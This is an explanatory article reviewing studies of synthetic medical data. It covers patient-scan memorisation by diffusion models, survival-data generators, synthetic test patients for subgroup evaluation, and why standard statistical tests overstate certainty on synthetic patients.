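*Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first test of this kind on three-dimensional scans. The test used latent diffusion models, which compress each scan with an autoencoder and add and remove noise in the compressed version. The first training set contained 242 cubes, 64 voxels (3D pixels) on each side, cut from the heart CT scans of 65 patients. Each cube surrounded a plaque, a deposit in the wall of a coronary artery. The trained model then generated 1,000 new cubes.

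To find copies, the researchers trained a second network to turn each cube into 32 numbers. It was trained to give similar numbers to a cube and its flipped or rotated versions, and dissimilar numbers to different cubes, so that mirrored copies would also be found. For each training cube, the researchers picked the generated cube with the most similar numbers, and two people judged by eye whether it was a copy. The generative model had copied 59 percent of the training cubes, or about 143 of the 242.

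A model trained with data augmentation copied 41 percent, or about 99 cubes. The test also catches flipped and rotated copies, so the drop is not only due to missed copies. Dar and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps because the model sees a cube in exactly the same form less often.

Augmentation reduces copying less when measured by patient than by cube, because each patient contributed 3.7 cubes on average. If every patient had about that many and the model copied cubes independently, about 96 percent of patients would have at least one copied cube without augmentation, and about 86 percent with it.

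The second training set held 904 knee MRI scans. From 3,600 generated scans, the group again picked the closest match for each training scan, then checked 150 of these pairs by eye and found that 33 percent were copies. They attribute the lower figure to the larger dataset, which is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in body part, scanner and resolution. The two cases show that a model with standard published settings can copy patient scans on a large scale, but they are not enough to estimate how many scans a hospital needs to avoid this.

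### More datasets and other generators

*Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test two years later on four datasets, with diffusion models from two widely used software packages, MedDiff and MONAI. Each model generated as many scans as it had trained on. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for MedDiff and the second for MONAI.

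| Scans | Training set | Training scans copied | Generated scans that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT cubes | 242 | 44%, 41% | 92%, 83% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40%, 48% | 76%, 87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25%, 31% | 37%, 51% |
| X-rays (2D) | 10,000 | 33% (MONAI only) | 55% (MONAI only) |

The third column understates the problem. A program that only copied training scans at random would reproduce about 63 percent of them in that many draws, because it would pick some scans several times and others never. The 44 percent for the heart cubes is not far below that. Copies made up 92 percent of the output. If the model had been equally likely to copy each cube, they would have covered about 60 percent of the training set, so it must have copied some cubes much more often than others.

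This time the group detected copies with a similarity threshold instead of checking every pair. For each training scan they found the most similar validation scan, a real scan held out of training, and set the threshold so that only 5 percent of training scans had a validation scan above it. With equal numbers of generated and validation scans, as for the brain scans and X-rays, the test should wrongly flag about 5 percent of training scans. For the heart cubes, there were 242 generated cubes but only 58 validation cubes, and a larger pool is likely to contain closer matches by chance, so the false rate could be as high as $1-0.95^{242/58}$, or 19 percent. The actual rate was probably lower. One person labelled 100 random pairs by eye, and by those labels the threshold had wrongly flagged only 5 to 7 percent of the heart cubes that were not copies.

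In tests by Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues on three 3D datasets, a transformer that generates a compressed scan one code at a time copied more than either diffusion model. It reproduced 50 percent of the heart cubes, 58 percent of the knee scans and 40 percent of the brain scans. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that diffusion models are more prone to copying than other generators. On the X-rays, a GAN generated reasonably realistic images without copying, and radiologists rated them close to those of the diffusion model. Another GAN, trained on the 3D scans, failed to produce realistic ones.

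The X-ray result also suggests that a dataset size that is safe for one kind of image may not be safe for another. Gu and colleagues found almost no copies from a diffusion model trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, but here a model trained on 10,000 X-rays copied a third of them. X-rays look more alike than photographs of animals and vehicles, and the two models differed in design and training. In further tests, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues found that augmentation, smaller networks and larger datasets reduced copying, while training for too long increased it.

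### What copying means for sharing scans

Someone who has another scan of a patient could identify the patient by matching it to a synthetic copy. How easy this would be depends on how much detail the copy keeps. The copied heart cubes kept most of their detail, but the copied knee scans kept only the overall structure and lost small features. Nobody has yet shown that a blurred copy is harmless, and several groups have already published synthetic scans or generators trained on private or restricted data.

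A hospital could search the synthetic scans for copies and delete them before publication. On the X-rays, the threshold caught 83 percent of the copies that a person had identified, so a similar filter would miss about one copy in six. Filtering the scans also wouldn't help if the hospital published the generator, because anyone could then produce as many scans as they like. As the number of generated scans grows, copies appear from more of the patients whose scans are rarely copied, so they are at risk too.

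Augmentation alone doesn't make publication safe either, since 41 percent of the heart cubes were still copies. Differential privacy is a stronger safeguard. It adds noise during training to put a mathematical limit on how much any one patient can influence the model. The noise usually lowers image quality, most of all when the dataset is small.

### Survival records of heart-attack patients

Tables of patient data raise the same question about subgroups as images do, and one can check them with simpler measures than FID. Survival data record how long each patient lived after, say, a heart attack. Many patients are still alive when a study ends or drop out earlier, so researchers know only that they survived at least that long. The Kaplan–Meier curve takes this into account. It estimates the share of patients alive after time $t$ as

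$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{k:\,\tau_k\le t}\frac{r_k-m_k}{r_k}$$

where $m_k$ patients die at time $\tau_k$ and $r_k$ were still under observation just before. If 5 of 100 patients die in the first week, 20 leave the study and 3 of the remaining 75 die in the second week, the estimate after two weeks is 0.95 × 0.96, or 91 percent.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Survival Data Generation*, built a GAN called SurvTabGen that trains directly on this curve. After generating a batch of patients, the program measures the gap between the synthetic and real curves and gives a higher reward when the gap is smaller. They tested the method on seven datasets, including one that follows 500 heart-attack patients. The next table gives the average gap for that dataset, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points. SurvivalGAN, Ashhad and SurvDiff are earlier generators for survival data.

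| Patients | SurvTabGen | SurvivalGAN | Ashhad | SurvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 0.035 | 0.092 | 0.158 | 0.179 |
| Under 65 | 0.131 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.283 |
| 65 to 74 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.077 | 0.180 |
| 75 and over | 0.079 | 0.131 | 0.239 | 0.121 |

SurvTabGen has by far the best overall score, but SurvivalGAN and Ashhad do better on patients under 65. SurvivalGAN's lead there is clear, at more than three times the spread between repeated runs. Ashhad's lead is within that spread, as is SurvTabGen's lead over Ashhad for patients aged 65 to 74.

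SurvTabGen's error is also larger in every age group than for all patients together. This can happen when errors in different groups cancel. Suppose that 95 percent of younger patients and 60 percent of older ones survive a year, and that a generator gives 85 and 70 percent. If the two groups are equally large, overall survival is 77.5 percent in both the real and the generated data, so the overall curve is exactly right at one year. SurvTabGen's reward allows such errors because every patient in a batch receives the same reward, which depends only on the overall curve.

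Nguyen and colleagues take the table as a sign that training on the overall curve also helps preserve survival patterns in subgroups. This holds for patients over 75 but not for the youngest group. The overall score also favors the method, since it measures almost exactly what the reward trained the model to improve. The spread between runs reflects repeated training, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 500 patients. A survival rate of 70 percent estimated from a third of them would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

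The overall curve is also a poor guide to how useful synthetic patients are. The researchers trained programs to predict survival on synthetic heart-attack patients and tested them on real ones, using the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a program ranks in the right order. Data from SurvDiff, which had the worst overall curve of the four, gave a C-index of 0.742, slightly higher than SurvTabGen's 0.728. Real training data gave 0.769, higher than any synthetic dataset.

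### Synthetic patients as a test set

A generative model can also produce synthetic patients for testing a prediction model on small groups. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, using hourly intensive care measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Their data came from two American datasets, MIMIC (38,129 patients) and eICU (113,380 patients). They split the patients by age, sex and ethnicity into 32 subgroups.

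Even large collections have too few patients for reliable tests at this level of detail. The generator trained on 45 percent of each collection, which for MIMIC is about 536 patients per subgroup on average. A test on a fifth of those would include about 107 patients, of whom only about 9 would have died. The usual score for such programs is AUROC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Nine deaths are too few to measure AUROC well.

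For each subgroup, they treated the AUROC on 80 percent of its real patients as the true value. They compared this with the AUROC on the other 20 percent and on a synthetic group as large as the 80 percent. The errors below are averages over all subgroups for the best generator, an improved version of an existing diffusion model.

| Collection and task | Error, small real test | Error, synthetic test | Subgroups where the synthetic test was closer |
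|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

The improvement is less impressive than it seems, because the generator had trained on the patients who serve as the truth. A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Take a subgroup with $n$ patients and treat AUROC as a simple average with variance $\sigma^2$ per patient. The small test and the truth come from separate patients, so they typically differ by

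$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.2n}+\frac{1}{0.8n}}=\frac{2.5\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

If the generator only copies its training patients, its synthetic group is a random draw from all $n$, which include the 80 percent, and the typical difference is about $1.22\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. Such a generator would cut the error by 51 percent and come closer to the truth than the small real test in about 72 percent of subgroups. The best generator in the table cut the error by 33 to 43 percent. A fairer experiment would take the truth from patients the generator had never trained on.

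Anyone who holds the data could more simply test the prediction program on all $n$ real patients in the generator's training set, because the program had trained on other patients. Synthetic test patients are useful mainly to outsiders, such as regulators, who aren't allowed to see the real ones. Privacy is essential for this use, but Ibrahim and colleagues say that their method still lacks a formal privacy analysis.

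They also tested HealthGen, which *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* introduced in 2022 to generate patients from under-represented groups. Across all its synthetic patients, the measured AUROC was off by 0.13 to 0.19, compared with 0.003 to 0.014 for the best generator. A generator designed for small groups may therefore still be too inaccurate for testing programs on those groups.

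### Skin conditions in under-represented patients

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used generated images to train a classifier that recognises 27 skin conditions. Their diffusion model took the condition and a patient attribute, such as sex, as inputs. They generated equal numbers of images of men and women, rather than weighting the images of the smaller group, and kept each condition as common as in the real data. They trained the classifier on 75 percent generated and 25 percent real images.

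To test the method on a small group, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues removed most of the men from the labelled training data, leaving 8,972 images of women and 115 of men, according to the study's earlier preprint (2023). On new patients from the same American source, the classifier's sensitivity to skin cancers (the share it caught) was 27.3 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of a classifier trained without generated images. On Australian patients it was 63.5 percent higher, also in relative terms, and the gap in performance between men and women shrank to less than a seventh of its size. Showing the classifier the existing images of men more often, which amounts to up-weighting them, narrowed the gap only slightly.

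Besides the 115 men, the generator trained on unlabelled images from the American, Australian and Colombian sources, which probably included many men. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that generated examples can do what weights cannot, and the gain in Australia may come partly from the extra images of Australians. Similarly, in an experiment on tissue slides, two of the three hospitals contributed only 100 labelled images each, but the generator also had 1.8 million unlabelled ones. These results show how to manage with few labels, which is a different problem from having few images.

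The quality checks also leave some doubt. Three dermatologists looked at 488 generated images and found half of them good enough for a diagnosis. They identified the intended condition 56 percent of the time, about as often as other dermatologists did with real images (54 percent). The training set had fewer than 50 examples of melanoma. The preprint shows generated melanomas next to the training images with the most similar pixels, but this comparison can miss shifted or mirrored copies. Ktena and colleagues describe memorisation of rare conditions as an unsolved problem.

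### Whether generated images can replace real ones

*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven recent methods for making extra training images under the same conditions. The methods mostly start from Stable Diffusion. They create variants of a real training image by adding noise to it and letting the model remove the noise. Stronger noise allows larger differences from the original. The researchers made five variants of each real image.

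The gains were large for everyday objects. A classifier trained from scratch on 25 real images for each of the roughly 100 categories in the Caltech-101 collection got 50 percent of test images right, and 76 percent with the best set of generated images added. Stable Diffusion had trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and could already depict most of these objects, so its images added information that the 25 real images per category did not contain.

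Some of that gain may come from longer training. Adding five variants per image makes the dataset six times as large, so each pass through it takes six times as many steps. When the researchers randomly replaced real images with the same generated ones, which kept the dataset at its original size, accuracy on Caltech-101 was only 56 percent.

Generated images helped less with specialised subjects. With 10 real images of each of seven kinds of skin lesion, accuracy rose from 39.6 to 42.3 percent with the best method and fell with three others. On a collection of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, every method tested lowered accuracy, from 41.9 percent to between 32.9 and 39.0 percent. Related species differ so little that the generated images often showed the wrong details. When the task was to name only the broader biological order, the best method raised accuracy by half a percentage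 point.

The experiments used training sets of several sizes, so they also show how much generated images help compared with more real ones. The table shows results for the best method in each case.

| Task | Real images per class | Accuracy, real only | Accuracy, with generated images | Accuracy with more real images, none generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 5 | 52.2% | 63.4% | 69.9% (10 per class) |
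| Aircraft types | 5 | 32.3% | 40.6% | 52.6% (10 per class) |
| Blood cells | 5 | 60.0% | 70.7% | 77.7% (25 per class) |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 39.6% | 42.3% | 50.5% (50 per class) |

For birds and aircraft, five more real images per class helped more than all the generated ones. For blood cells and skin lesions, the comparison uses five times as many real images, so we can't tell from it how many extra real images would help as much as the generated ones. Choosing the best method after seeing the results also makes the generated images look better than they are.

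Removing the real images usually lowered accuracy. A classifier trained on 100 real images per class of CIFAR-100 reached 55 percent. Adding one method's variants raised this to 68 percent, but training on the variants alone gave 32 percent. A second method first fine-tuned the generator on the real images, and its variants alone gave 56 percent, about the same as the real images.

On the smallest blood-cell dataset, which had 40 real images, the best method used an unmodified Stable Diffusion to change each cell only a little, raising accuracy from 60.0 to 70.7 percent. The same kind of changes made with a generator fine-tuned on those 40 images raised it to only 61.7 percent. Small changes keep the features that identify a cell type, as shifting or recolouring a picture does, and 40 images were too few to teach the generator those features.

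Without outside data, a generator cannot add information, as the theorem of Dale and colleagues implies, but it can still help a classifier by smoothing over gaps between examples. In the intensive-care study, prediction models trained on synthetic patients from the diffusion models had an AUROC about 0.003 to 0.011 lower than those trained on the real patients, so the synthetic patients were a good substitute. But the generators had trained on more than 17,000 patients, and the loss was larger with the few hundred heart-attack patients.

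### Why standard tests overstate certainty

Classifiers trained on generated images are safe to judge as long as the test images are real. The danger is greater when a researcher receives synthetic patients and analyses them as if they were real. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on $n$ patients and publishes $m$ synthetic ones, and someone estimates the average blood pressure. Assume the generator is as good as one can hope, so that its own average equals that of the $n$ real patients. The synthetic average then contains two random errors, one from the choice of the real patients and one from drawing the synthetic ones:

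$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{synthetic mean})=\sigma^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

A standard test uses only $\sigma^2/m$, because it treats the $m$ patients as independent draws from the population. Its margin of error is therefore too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1+m/n}$. The table shows the actual false alarm rate of a test designed to have a 5 percent rate.

| Synthetic patients per real patient | True error relative to the reported one | False alarms |
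|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 17% |
| 4 | 2.2 times | 38% |
| 10 | 3.3 times | 55% |
| 100 | 10 times | 85% |

Associations between variables have the same problem. In 100 patients, chance alone produces a correlation at least as strong as 0.1 between a drug and an outcome about a third of the time. A generator that learns such a correlation faithfully will reproduce it in 10,000 synthetic patients, and a standard test on those patients will give a probability below one in a billion billion that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong.

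Multiplying the reported margin of error by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$ corrects the calculation, but the hospital must publish $n$. For a subgroup, $n$ is the number of real patients in that subgroup. The correction fails if the generator has errors. If its young heart-attack patients die too early, as they might with the survival data above, adding more synthetic patients only makes the wrong answer look more precise. If the synthetic patients vary less than real ones, the estimate of $\sigma$ will also be too small.

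The same objection applies to the plan to use synthetic patients for what Ibrahim and colleagues call "precise subgroup evaluation with narrow confidence intervals". A thousand synthetic patients from a subgroup with 100 real ones would give an interval about a third as wide as it should be. A hospital can avoid the problem by letting outsiders develop an analysis on synthetic patients, then running it on the real records and returning only the result.
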